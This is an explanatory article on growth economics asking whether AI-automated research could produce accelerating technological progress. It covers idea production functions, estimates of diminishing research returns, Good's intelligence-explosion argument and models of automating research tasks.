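# Whether automating research with AI creates a self-reinforcing research loop

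## How economists model the production of ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of research, including some of the research that produces better AI. Economists who study growth have begun to ask whether, if AI's share of research keeps rising, research will become more productive, whether it will attract more money, and whether each advance will bring the next one sooner.

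Better technology could speed up research in two ways. In the technological loop, it makes further research more productive directly, as when a better AI model helps to design its successor. In the economic loop, it raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more machines and more research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, but one that may also change how new ideas are produced. Whether either loop accelerates or fades depends on how much new technology a given amount of research yields, and on how that yield changes as technology advances. Growth economists were using this relation long before they applied it to AI.

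### Why ideas differ from objects

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, illustrates this with computers and software. A million office workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program, because somebody has to write the code only once and all of them can then run it at the same time.

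Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), work that won him a Nobel Prize in 2018. He also described technology as partially excludable, meaning that a firm can partly prevent rivals from using its new design. Firms pay for research because this lets them profit from the designs it produces.

Because ideas are nonrival, a company can double a factory's output without inventing its design again. It can build an identical factory on identical land, with the same machines and the same number of workers. Since doubling all the objects already doubles output, doubling them and also improving the design more than doubles it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. This means a larger world with more inventors can be richer for everybody. The reasoning applies to the world,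 or to a group of countries that share discoveries, rather than to each country separately. As Jones remarks, nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only through ideas from Luxembourg.

### The idea production function

Write A for the level of technology. For a whole economy the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Write R for research effort, which in the older models means the number of researchers. The idea production function is the equation for how fast technology improves:

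dA/dt = v · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the improvement in technology per year. On the right, v is a constant that sets the scale, and the two exponents contain the model's economic assumptions.

The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is one half, it raises the rate by only about 41 per cent, because some researchers repeat each other's work or have to wait for results that extra people cannot speed up.

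The exponent β is the difficulty parameter, and its meaning is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the yearly improvement into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = v · R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so the same research effort produces a lower growth rate of technology as technology advances. If β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves this rate, and if β = 3, it cuts the rate to an eighth. If β = 0, past discoveries don't affect the rate, and if β is below zero, they raise it.

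Many papers write φ for 1−β, which emphasizes absolute additions to technology rather than its proportional growth. If β is between zero and one, better knowledge lets researchers add more to technology in absolute units than their predecessors did, but the additions grow more slowly than the total. If β is above one, even the absolute additions shrink.

Long-run growth depends on how the exponents compare. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (This is exact when λ is one, or when effort has long been growing at a steady rate.) If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort doubles technology twice, a fourfold improvement. If r is 0.32, the same doubling of effort improves technology by only about 25 per cent, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek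 (2023) take a value close to this, about one third, from the main empirical study of the whole economy.

### Constant effort or growing effort

Romer's model is the case β = 0. The growth rate is then v · R^λ, which does not depend on A, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year indefinitely. Doubling the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Economists call this prediction a scale effect. It is hard to reconcile with the decades after the Second World War, when rich countries added researchers without growing any faster.

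Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made that objection and proposed a modified version of Romer's model to meet it. The modification amounts to letting β exceed zero. A rising A now drags growth down, and growth can hold steady only if research effort rises fast enough to cancel the drag. That requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β, or λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

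growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R

In a semi-endogenous growth model, the economy can follow a balanced growth path, in which output and technology each grow at a constant rate. On this path, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. If r is 0.32 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 per cent a year. If research effort stops growing, discovery continues, but technology's growth rate falls towards zero.

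The table shows the example for both cases, assuming λ = 1. In every cell, technology starts out growing at 1.28 per cent a year.

| Research effort | Romer's case (β = 0) | Jones's case (r = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Growth stays at 1.28% | Growth halves in 25 years and goes on falling |
| Grows 4% a year | Growth keeps rising and doubles about every 17 years | Growth stays at 1.28% |
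| Doubles once, on top of the path that kept growth steady | Growth is 2.56% for ever | Growth jumps to 2.56%, then drifts back to 1.28% |

The two cases differ in research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the research effort that produces it. In Romer's case with λ = 1, research productivity is constant. In the worked example for Jones's case, the growth rate stays constant while research effort rises 4 per cent a year, so research productivity falls by about 4 per cent a year, and after about 17 years the same amount of growth takes twice the effort. Economists can measure both growth rates and numbers of researchers, so they can test which case fits, and most of their estimates put β well above zero.

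In Jones's model, sustained growth in research effort ultimately comes from population growth. A country can move a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. It can also educate them better, but Jones points out that if each year of schooling makes a researcher about 5 per cent more productive, twenty years of schooling raise productivity by a fixed amount, and the next generation has to start from the beginning again. Once these one-off gains run out, research effort grows only as fast as the population. With population growing 1 per cent a year and r = 0.32, technology would grow by about a third of one per cent a year. AI puts in doubt the model's assumption that human researchers are the scarce input.

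Not every growth theorist accepts β > 0. One family of models keeps β at zero within each product line and lets the number of product lines grow with the population, so that researchers spread out and no single line gets more of them. Other theories, which Trammell and Korinek review, place the limit elsewhere. Experiments may have to follow one another in sequence, so that growth approaches a ceiling however many people do research. Or incentives may set the pace, because an innovator profits only until a competitor brings out something better. If innovations came ever faster, the profitable period would shrink until nobody wanted to pay for the next one. Under either of those two theories, a large increase in research effort from AI need not raise the long-run growth rate at all. Jones challenges the product-line models with evidence that ideas get harder to find even within single technologies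 and single firms, contrary to what those models assume. This evidence weakens the case for the product-line models but does less to undermine the idea of a limit on the speed of growth.

### What a larger research share buys

The research share is the fraction of output that goes to research. In Jones's simple model, people are the only input, so the share is the fraction of people who work as researchers. Suppose a government permanently doubles the share.

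Doubling the share of the population that does research permanently raises the growth rate in Romer's case. In Jones's case, growth speeds up only temporarily. Along a balanced growth path, the level of technology is proportional to R^r, where R is the share multiplied by the population. With r = 0.32, doubling the share multiplies technology by 2^0.32, which puts it about 25 per cent above the path it would otherwise have followed. Technology then grows at the old rate because the share is no longer rising. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

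The gain takes time to arrive, and Jones derives a formula for the transition. In the worked example, growth jumps from 1.28 to 2.56 per cent when the share doubles, then takes about ten years to fall halfway back. The length of the transition is very sensitive to β. For an economy whose growth starts at 2 per cent and is heading for 1 per cent, Jones puts the halfway point at 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. This makes the transition hard to predict, because data on growth and research effort give a much better estimate of the ratio r than of λ and β separately. An r of one third could mean β = 3 with no duplication, or β = 1 with a lot of duplication. Long-run growth would be the same in both cases, but the economy would settle down within a couple of decades in the first case and within a lifetime in the second.

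A level effect can also be large while it lasts. Jones breaks down growth in American GDP per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2 per cent a year. Rising education accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that, a larger working share of the population for 0.2, and TFP growth for the remaining 1.3. Within TFP growth, Jones attributes 0.3 points to better use of people and capital (for instance, as discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of skilled work), 0.7 to the rising research share, and only 0.3 to population growth. So more than 80 per cent of this growth came from changes that cannot continue for ever. Jones calls the split within TFP a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes returns of one third and a labour force growing at 1 per cent a year, and attributes the remainder to the rising research share. An AI system that multiplied research effort once and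 then stopped improving could similarly raise growth for decades, even in a model where it has no effect on long-run growth.

### When more ideas meant more people

A loop like the one people now expect from AI may have run before, with humans in place of machines. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models the feedback loop between population and technology over a million years. Population is as large as the land can feed with the technology of the day. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and because ideas are nonrival, the whole population benefits from each invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. Because population grows in line with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size, so it grows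 much faster than exponentially.

The long record fits surprisingly well. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then to the year 1, by 0.073 per cent a year up to 1600, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Estimates of the population in 10,000 BC are rough, but no plausible error would reverse the upward trend.

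Kremer's other evidence is geographical. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 the regions' technology ranked in order of size. The Old World was the most advanced; the Americas had cities and calendars; mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools; Tasmanians had neither of these tools; and Flinders Island's last inhabitants had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of that exact order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also predicts a population density for the Americas in 1500 of about 0.06 people per square kilometre, far below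 the estimate Kremer uses, 0.36.

Kremer's finding that the loop can survive when β is above zero bears directly on AI. In the general version of the model, population growth still rises with population as long as r is larger than land's share of output, which measures how badly crowding hurts. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of that share, and uses 0.1 as an illustration once capital enters the model. Returns of 0.32 would be well above 0.1 but just below one third. So a loop can accelerate even while ideas are getting harder to find, provided each new idea brings in enough extra inventors to compensate.

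Rising incomes eventually broke this loop. Population can grow only so fast, and once technology grew faster, income per person began to rise. More food had meant more surviving children when people were poor, but at higher incomes parents had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. Parents probably had fewer children in part because education took longer and because better-paid work meant giving up more income to spend time on children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880 and notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2 per cent a year since about 1900. On Davidson's account, growth has been steady because the number of researchers has grown just fast enough to offset the diminishing returns to research, which is Jones's balanced growth path.

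Extrapolating such a loop without asking what might break it gives silly answers. In 1960 Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, whom Kremer describes as electrical engineers, fitted a curve of this shape to world population and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve implied that the population growth rate would keep rising, but by Kremer's figures it fell from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. The curve had described the past well, but it failed because rising output stopped speeding up population growth. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, because output can buy more AI systems whether or not people have more children.

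### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known version of the AI loop predates all of these growth models and doesn't involve economics. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

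Good's argument establishes that each machine can improve on the one before, but not by how much. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of Good's reasoning, identifies the missing premise as the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker might design a successor only 5 per cent better than itself, which designs one only 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Every generation would improve on the last, as Good said, but the machines' intelligence would never exceed the original maker's by more than about 21 per cent.

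Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the unknown quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. At 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes, but slightly below one it would have levelled off. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he is right not to, since nobody can calculate the figure for machine intelligence as Enrico Fermi could for uranium. But the comparison shows why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because a process in which every step helps the next can still die away.

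Whether automated research would speed up growth depends on how fast returns to research diminish. Good's passage gives no figure for this, but economists can try to measure it with the idea production function. If machines did all the research, and research effort therefore rose in proportion to technology, growth would speed up when λ is larger than β and slow down when β is larger than λ.

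## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of how quickly returns to research diminish. It compares the growth of technology with the research effort behind it for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy, and finds that research productivity fell in nearly every case. These results support the semi-endogenous growth model, which Jones also devised. Few economists doubt that research spending has grown much faster than productivity, but they disagree about the cause, which affects what would happen if machines took over the research.

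### How to count research and ideas

Research takes laboratories, computers and chemicals as well as people. To get a single measure of effort, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. If a company spends $10 million on research in a year when these workers earn $100,000, its research effort is 100. Dividing by consumer prices instead would count a pay rise for researchers as extra research.

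They measure output by the growth rate of technology, which in effect defines an idea as anything that raises technology by a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's commentary *Must-Read* calls this measure odd. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first did. That this takes more researchers is not surprising. Measured in transistors, each researcher was achieving over a million times more than in the early 1970s.

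Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. But percentages are the right measure for a self-reinforcing loop, because acceleration means a rising growth rate.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35 per cent a year. It held for nearly half a century. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of more than 35 companies. They counted all spending by specialists such as Intel, but only part of the spending by conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, in proportion to their semiconductor patents. Maintaining that growth rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity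 fell by 6.8 per cent a year.

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on them grew much faster. For seed yields as a group, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year. The rate depends on what counts as relevant research. For corn, the decline was 9.9 per cent a year counting only work on the plant itself, and 6.2 per cent counting work on crop protection too. Cotton was an exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3 per cent a year on the broader measure.

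In medicine, Bloom and colleagues calculated the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial. For cancer, this figure rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. The number of new drugs per researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

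Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of innovation. For the 469 companies whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at about 12 per cent of these companies. The main calculation leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those decades, treating any growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, research productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9.

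For the whole economy, research effort means investment in intellectual property, which includes software, books and films as well as research and development (R&D). This investment rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

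### How two growth rates give β

If λ is one, every 1 per cent rise in technology lowers research productivity by about β per cent, which gives a simple way to calculate β:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

For the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year while TFP grew by a little over 1.6 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 3.1. The estimate in the 2017 working paper was 3.4. For chips, β is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. The table also shows the returns to research, r, which is 1/β when λ is one.

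| What improved | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP), 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, narrow measure of research, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yields, broad measure of research, 1969–2009 | 3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Sales of listed companies, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the highest returns in the table. Doubling the cumulative research on chips doubles their density five times, a 32-fold increase, whereas the same doubling for corn raises yields by about 10 per cent. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, and at that rate even a β of 0.2 lowers research productivity by 7 per cent a year. Corn yields grew by only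 about 1.4 per cent a year, so a fall of 9.9 per cent a year in research productivity implies a very high β.

Companies kept paying for chip research even though research productivity was falling, because demand for better chips was growing so fast. A rapid fall in research productivity can therefore be a sign that a field rewards research well and has attracted a lot of it. The fall by itself is no reason to think that a research loop in that field would fade.

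The choice of wage affects these numbers somewhat. The average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college, in which case pay for a given level of talent rose faster than average graduate pay. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues add 1 per cent a year to wage growth in an online appendix, and β for the economy drops to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead of a wage gives 2.6. β for chip density stays at 0.2 with either change. Measuring output by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of transistor density gives a β of 0.3, which would put r nearer three than five.

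### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. If something else was holding growth back, such as regulation or weaker competition, they would mistake it for a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore use patents as a direct count of ideas, and separately examine how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched patents to confidential Census Bureau records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

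These records show the same puzzle as before: research spending rose about threefold without a matching rise in the growth of sales per worker. But patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Patents that other firms cite also rose relative to spending, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose wording departs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Patents per dollar fell among publicly traded companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues had studied, but those companies' share of American patents was shrinking. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices, not researchers' wages. Since skilled workers' wages generally rose faster than prices, this choice probably understates the increase in patents per dollar.

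They also estimate how a firm's patents respond when the firm does more research. The elasticity rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s, so doubling a firm's research was associated with about 20 per cent more patents in the earlier period and about 40 per cent more in the later one. The estimate is not causal, since a good year could raise both research and patenting. It also concerns single firms, so it provides little evidence about duplication between them, which is part of what λ measures for a whole economy.

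Some of Fort and colleagues' results fit their paper's title less well. Their ratio of patents to research spending covers only firms in the government's R&D surveys, whose share of patents fell from 65 to 59 per cent. Broader measures based on payrolls, however, gave similar elasticities. They also tested whether firms came to patent less for reasons unrelated to their own research. They found a clear decline in only two of 18 tests, but one of these was the most direct, which compares patents granted with research spending. Part of that decline may result from the calculation itself, because a rising elasticity can lower the estimate of what firms would patent with little research.

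A larger difficulty is that it is unclear how much technological progress a patent represents. When β is below one, a researcher adds more to technology in absolute terms as it advances, even if percentage growth gets harder. If each patent is a fixed absolute addition, rising patents per dollar are evidence against a β of 3.1 but are consistent with a β of 0.5. If each patent is a fixed percentage improvement, rising patents per dollar would imply a β below zero, and growth should have sped up unless something else held it back.

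Fort and colleagues find that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link was strongest in the most recent years. But growth from other sources weakened, especially after 2002. They write that this may be because firms now gain less from other firms' ideas. If so, the result is closer to Bloom and colleagues' than the two titles suggest, because an economy in which ideas spread less gets less technology from the same research.

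Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) report a similar pattern for American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. The effect of research on a firm's own productivity rose sharply, but innovations became obsolete sooner. A firm can earn more from each new product while the economy gains less if much of that income comes from making a rival's product obsolete.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. The Economic Innovation Group, in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs large numbers of AI researchers, because each human researcher contributes less and less. (Nathan Goldschlag, who co-wrote the patent study, works there.) If the problem instead lies in turning ideas into output, more ideas will help less. This would weaken the economic loop, which has to pass through output. It could leave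 the technological loop stronger than the estimate of 3.1 suggests, because an improvement in AI can speed up the next one before it shows up in GDP.

### Whether researchers became less able

Another explanation for part of the fall in research productivity is that the average researcher became less able. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note that people choose their occupations partly by ability. When research was a tiny profession, it could consist mostly of people with an unusual gift for it. As it took in a larger share of the workforce, it drew in people who were less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of this effect using a growth model and earnings data for researchers and other workers, and conclude that the average ability of researchers fell substantially.

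Ekerdt and Wu attribute this part of the decline to research's growing share of the workforce, so it is temporary. Once that share stops rising, researchers' average ability stops falling. The β that remains is lower than the measured β, so long-run growth is higher for a given rate of population growth.

A decline in researchers' ability is unlikely to explain the whole fall in research productivity since the 1930s, since that would require the average researcher to be 41 times less effective now than then. To halve β, ability would have to fall by about 2.5 per cent a year for some seventy years, to less than a fifth of its starting level. Bloom and colleagues' appendix includes an adjustment of 1 per cent a year for a related concern about graduates in general, which lowers β by about a fifth.

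### Other countries and "disruptive" science

The result does not seem to be limited to the United States. In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), Boeing and Hünermund repeated the firm-level calculation for China and Germany and found declines in both. They used much the same method, so their results are open to many of the same objections. Bloom and colleagues also replaced American research with the number of researchers in all OECD countries, which are mostly rich, since Americans use foreign discoveries too. That number rose 3.4-fold after 1981, and the decline in American research productivity was at least as large by this measure.

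Citation patterns provide further evidence. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) classes a work as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, suggesting that it made the earlier work unnecessary. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, average disruptiveness fell steeply in every broad field. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that the decline came largely from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest possible score, and missing references are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues answered that a substantial decline remains after removing those papers, even with their critics' own data and measure.

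Even if Park and colleagues are right, β can't be calculated from their result. Their index describes the average work, and the number of works has grown enormously. They found that the number of highly disruptive works per year stayed roughly constant. That would be consistent with falling research productivity, since many more people were producing about the same number of major advances, but it doesn't measure how fast technology improved.

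### Problems with estimating returns

In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain that even the ratio r is hard to estimate because it is often unclear whose research to count. For a chess program, one could count the few people who write the leading programs, or everybody who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower r. Bloom and colleagues dropped some cases for this reason. They had an excellent record of the falling price of light, but the improvements came from electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not compile a series for all the research involved.

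Contributions from other fields can push the estimate up instead. Stockfish, a free chess program, improved gradually from 2013 but jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, a technique from outside computer chess. A calculation that counts only chess programmers' work attributes that jump to them. The returns of five for chips may be too high for the same reason, since chipmakers also drew on advances in optics and materials that others had funded.

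Output is also uncertain, especially for the whole economy, because economists have to infer TFP. Their estimates of its growth depend on how they measure education, capital and GDP, and on whether they separate new technology from better use of existing resources. Jones's breakdown of American growth attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth to better use of people and capital. If only the remaining percentage point counts as new ideas, r falls from 0.32 to about 0.25, whereas Ekerdt and Wu's correction raises it.

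Dividing one growth rate by another also assumes a balanced growth path, and Erdil and colleagues call the method naive and its estimates rough. Suppose r is 0.5 and research effort has long grown by 2 per cent a year, so that technology grows by 1 per cent. If effort then starts to grow by 4 per cent a year, technology at first still grows by about 1 per cent, and the division gives 0.25, half the true value. Technology's growth will eventually reach 2 per cent, but reaching even 1.5 per cent takes about 27 years if λ is one and about 55 years if λ is one half, which is longer than many data series.

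The figures for listed companies show how much this can matter. Their research effort grew by 6.7 per cent a year, and the reported β of 1.1 implies that their sales grew by about 10 per cent a year. Dividing sales growth by effort growth gives an r of 1.5, but 1/β gives 0.9. The two differ because the companies' growth was slowing, so they were not on a balanced path. The β of 1.1 doesn't depend on a balanced path, but it does assume that λ is exactly one. If machines did all the research, growth would accelerate with a true r of 1.5 and slow with a true r of 0.9.

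Some evidence also suggests that λ is well below one. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which pool many earlier estimates. The pooled results show fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort at any one time, and only a mild effect from the growing stock of past ideas. These results fit a low λ and a low β better than a λ of one and a β of 3.1.

Better statistics can only partly solve this problem. Erdil and colleagues fit models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps in technology, instead of dividing two averages. They propose that any measure of research effort should, at a minimum, explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They report that often no available measure meets this standard. Research effort and technology both tend to rise smoothly, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of one on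 the other from a shared trend. The data are often too weak to show how much research achieves, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

### From human researchers to machines

These uncertainties still leave r well below one for the whole economy. TFP grew by about 1.6 per cent a year, so r would be one only if research effort had grown at the same rate. Research effort would then have risen about threefold since the 1930s, but it rose 23-fold. None of the corrections to wages or ability comes close to closing that gap, although Fort and colleagues' argument might if forces unrelated to ideas held back much of TFP growth. Estimates for individual technologies vary far more, from 0.14 for corn to 5 for chips, so neither the economy-wide figure nor the chip industry's can be used as an estimate for AI research.

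All these estimates also come from periods when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, whereas AI could multiply it within a few years. Over such a short time λ matters a great deal, and historical data provide little evidence about its value. A sudden tenfold rise in research effort would at first raise technology's growth rate tenfold if λ is 1, but only about twofold if λ is 0.32.

Some of what economists have measured may apply only to people. Ekerdt and Wu's effect depends on drawing from a limited pool of talent, but the ten-thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. There is also no obvious way to extend the measure of effort to AI. It divides spending by a graduate's wage, which gives no natural count of researchers when they are programs whose running costs may fall every year.

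The most important question is why β is above zero. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were receiving their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. He argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Machines that pass on their knowledge by copying it might escape much of that burden. But if ideas are harder to find because people have already made the easier discoveries, machines will face the same difficulty. Both causes lower research productivity in the same way, so estimating β from two growth rates does not show which is responsible.

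## What automation changes in the production of ideas

If a laboratory adopts AI and then makes discoveries three times as fast, AI has made its research more productive, but the effect on future growth depends on which of three changes occurred. AI may have given research a one-time increase in productivity, which raises the constant v in the idea production function. It may have replaced people with machines whose number can grow with the economy, which changes what research effort R consists of. Or it may have changed how quickly ideas get harder to find, which alters β, or λ if the change comes from duplication. A comparison of the laboratory before and after it adopted AI would look the same in all three cases, because they differ only in what happens afterwards.

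### A single push

With the economy-wide β of 3.1, λ set to one, and research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3 per cent a year. If AI triples v once and then stops improving, this growth rate triples immediately, then gradually falls back to 1.3 per cent.

| Years after v triples | Growth of technology per year | Lead over the old path |
|---|---|---|
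| 0 | 3.9% | none |
| 10 | 2.3% | 18% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 38% |
| Long run | 1.3% | 43% |

The permanent gain is a level effect of 43 per cent, since 3^(1/3.1) is about 1.43. Tripling the number of researchers would have had the same effect.

Many research instruments have probably provided a one-time gain. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) places AI in a line of aids to discovery that includes microscopes and X-ray crystallography. A biology laboratory gains a great deal from its first microscope, but it can't get the same gain again by buying another.

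If v instead rose by 3 per cent every year, technology's growth rate would be about one percentage point higher for as long as the rise continued. AI's long-run effect therefore depends more on whether it keeps making further contributions to research than on the size of its first one.

### Machines in place of researchers

Aghion and colleagues treat research as a collection of tasks, such as obtaining data, ordering supplies, running experiments and solving equations. They take this approach from economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of goods production. In Zeira's model, workers do each task until somebody invents a machine for it, after which one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour.

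The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ. If θ is one, total effort is a product in which each task has a fixed weight. Suppose the tasks have equal weights and people do all of them at first. When machines take over a share f of the tasks, a weight of f moves from labour to capital:

R = K^f · S^(1−f)

K is the stock of machines used in research, and S is the number of human researchers. The equation leaves out a constant. If f is one half, 10 per cent more machines raise research effort by about 5 per cent without any more researchers.

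Automation changes the long run because the number of machines can grow with the economy. If a fixed share of output goes into machines, their number eventually grows in proportion to output. Output grows more than in proportion to technology because better technology raises output, some of the extra output goes into machines, and those machines raise output again. With a capital share of α, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1−α) per cent, or about 1.67 per cent if α is 0.4.

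Putting this into the idea production function, with λ at one and a fixed number of people, makes the growth rate of technology proportional to a power of A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(f/(1−α) − β)

Automation leaves the difficulty parameter β unchanged, so each advance still makes the next percentage improvement harder to find. But each advance now also increases the amount of research, and f/(1−α) measures by how much. With β at 3.1, growth still slows as technology improves: a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to 12 per cent of its earlier level if people do all the research, 21 per cent if machines do half of it, and 37 per cent if machines do all of it. If β were 1, full automation of research would make each doubling of technology raise the growth rate by 59 per cent.

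Trammell and Korinek consider the simpler case in which output and machines grow only in proportion to technology. With r at one third, fully automated research doesn't accelerate by itself, but automation still raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

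The transition could bring much faster growth than these long-run figures. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable as the brain and used computing power as efficiently. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, technology would eventually reach about twice the level it would otherwise have had, even with r at 0.32. Growth would be fast for a long period, but it would not keep accelerating on its own.

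Aghion and colleagues' best-known examples end in explosive growth, but they assume a β much lower than 3.1, and neither would explode at that value. In one, machines do all the research while people still make all the goods, and growth explodes if β is below one. In another, machines do half the tasks in both research and goods production, and growth explodes with a β of one half. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof of the partial-automation result and supplied a correct proof.

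The argument so far assumes an elasticity of substitution, θ, of one, a convenient middle case. If θ were above one, accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even if machines never took over another task. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues regard a θ below one as the natural case. When θ is below one, tasks that are hard to automate limit research as a whole, and a single round of automation produces only a level effect. But if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows as it would with a growing population.

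Zeira's original model also fits the history of goods production poorly. In the model, growth and the capital share both rise as machines take over more work, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. People may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, or θ may be below one. Either way, calculations that assume a θ of one and a fixed list of tasks probably overstate the effect of partial automation.

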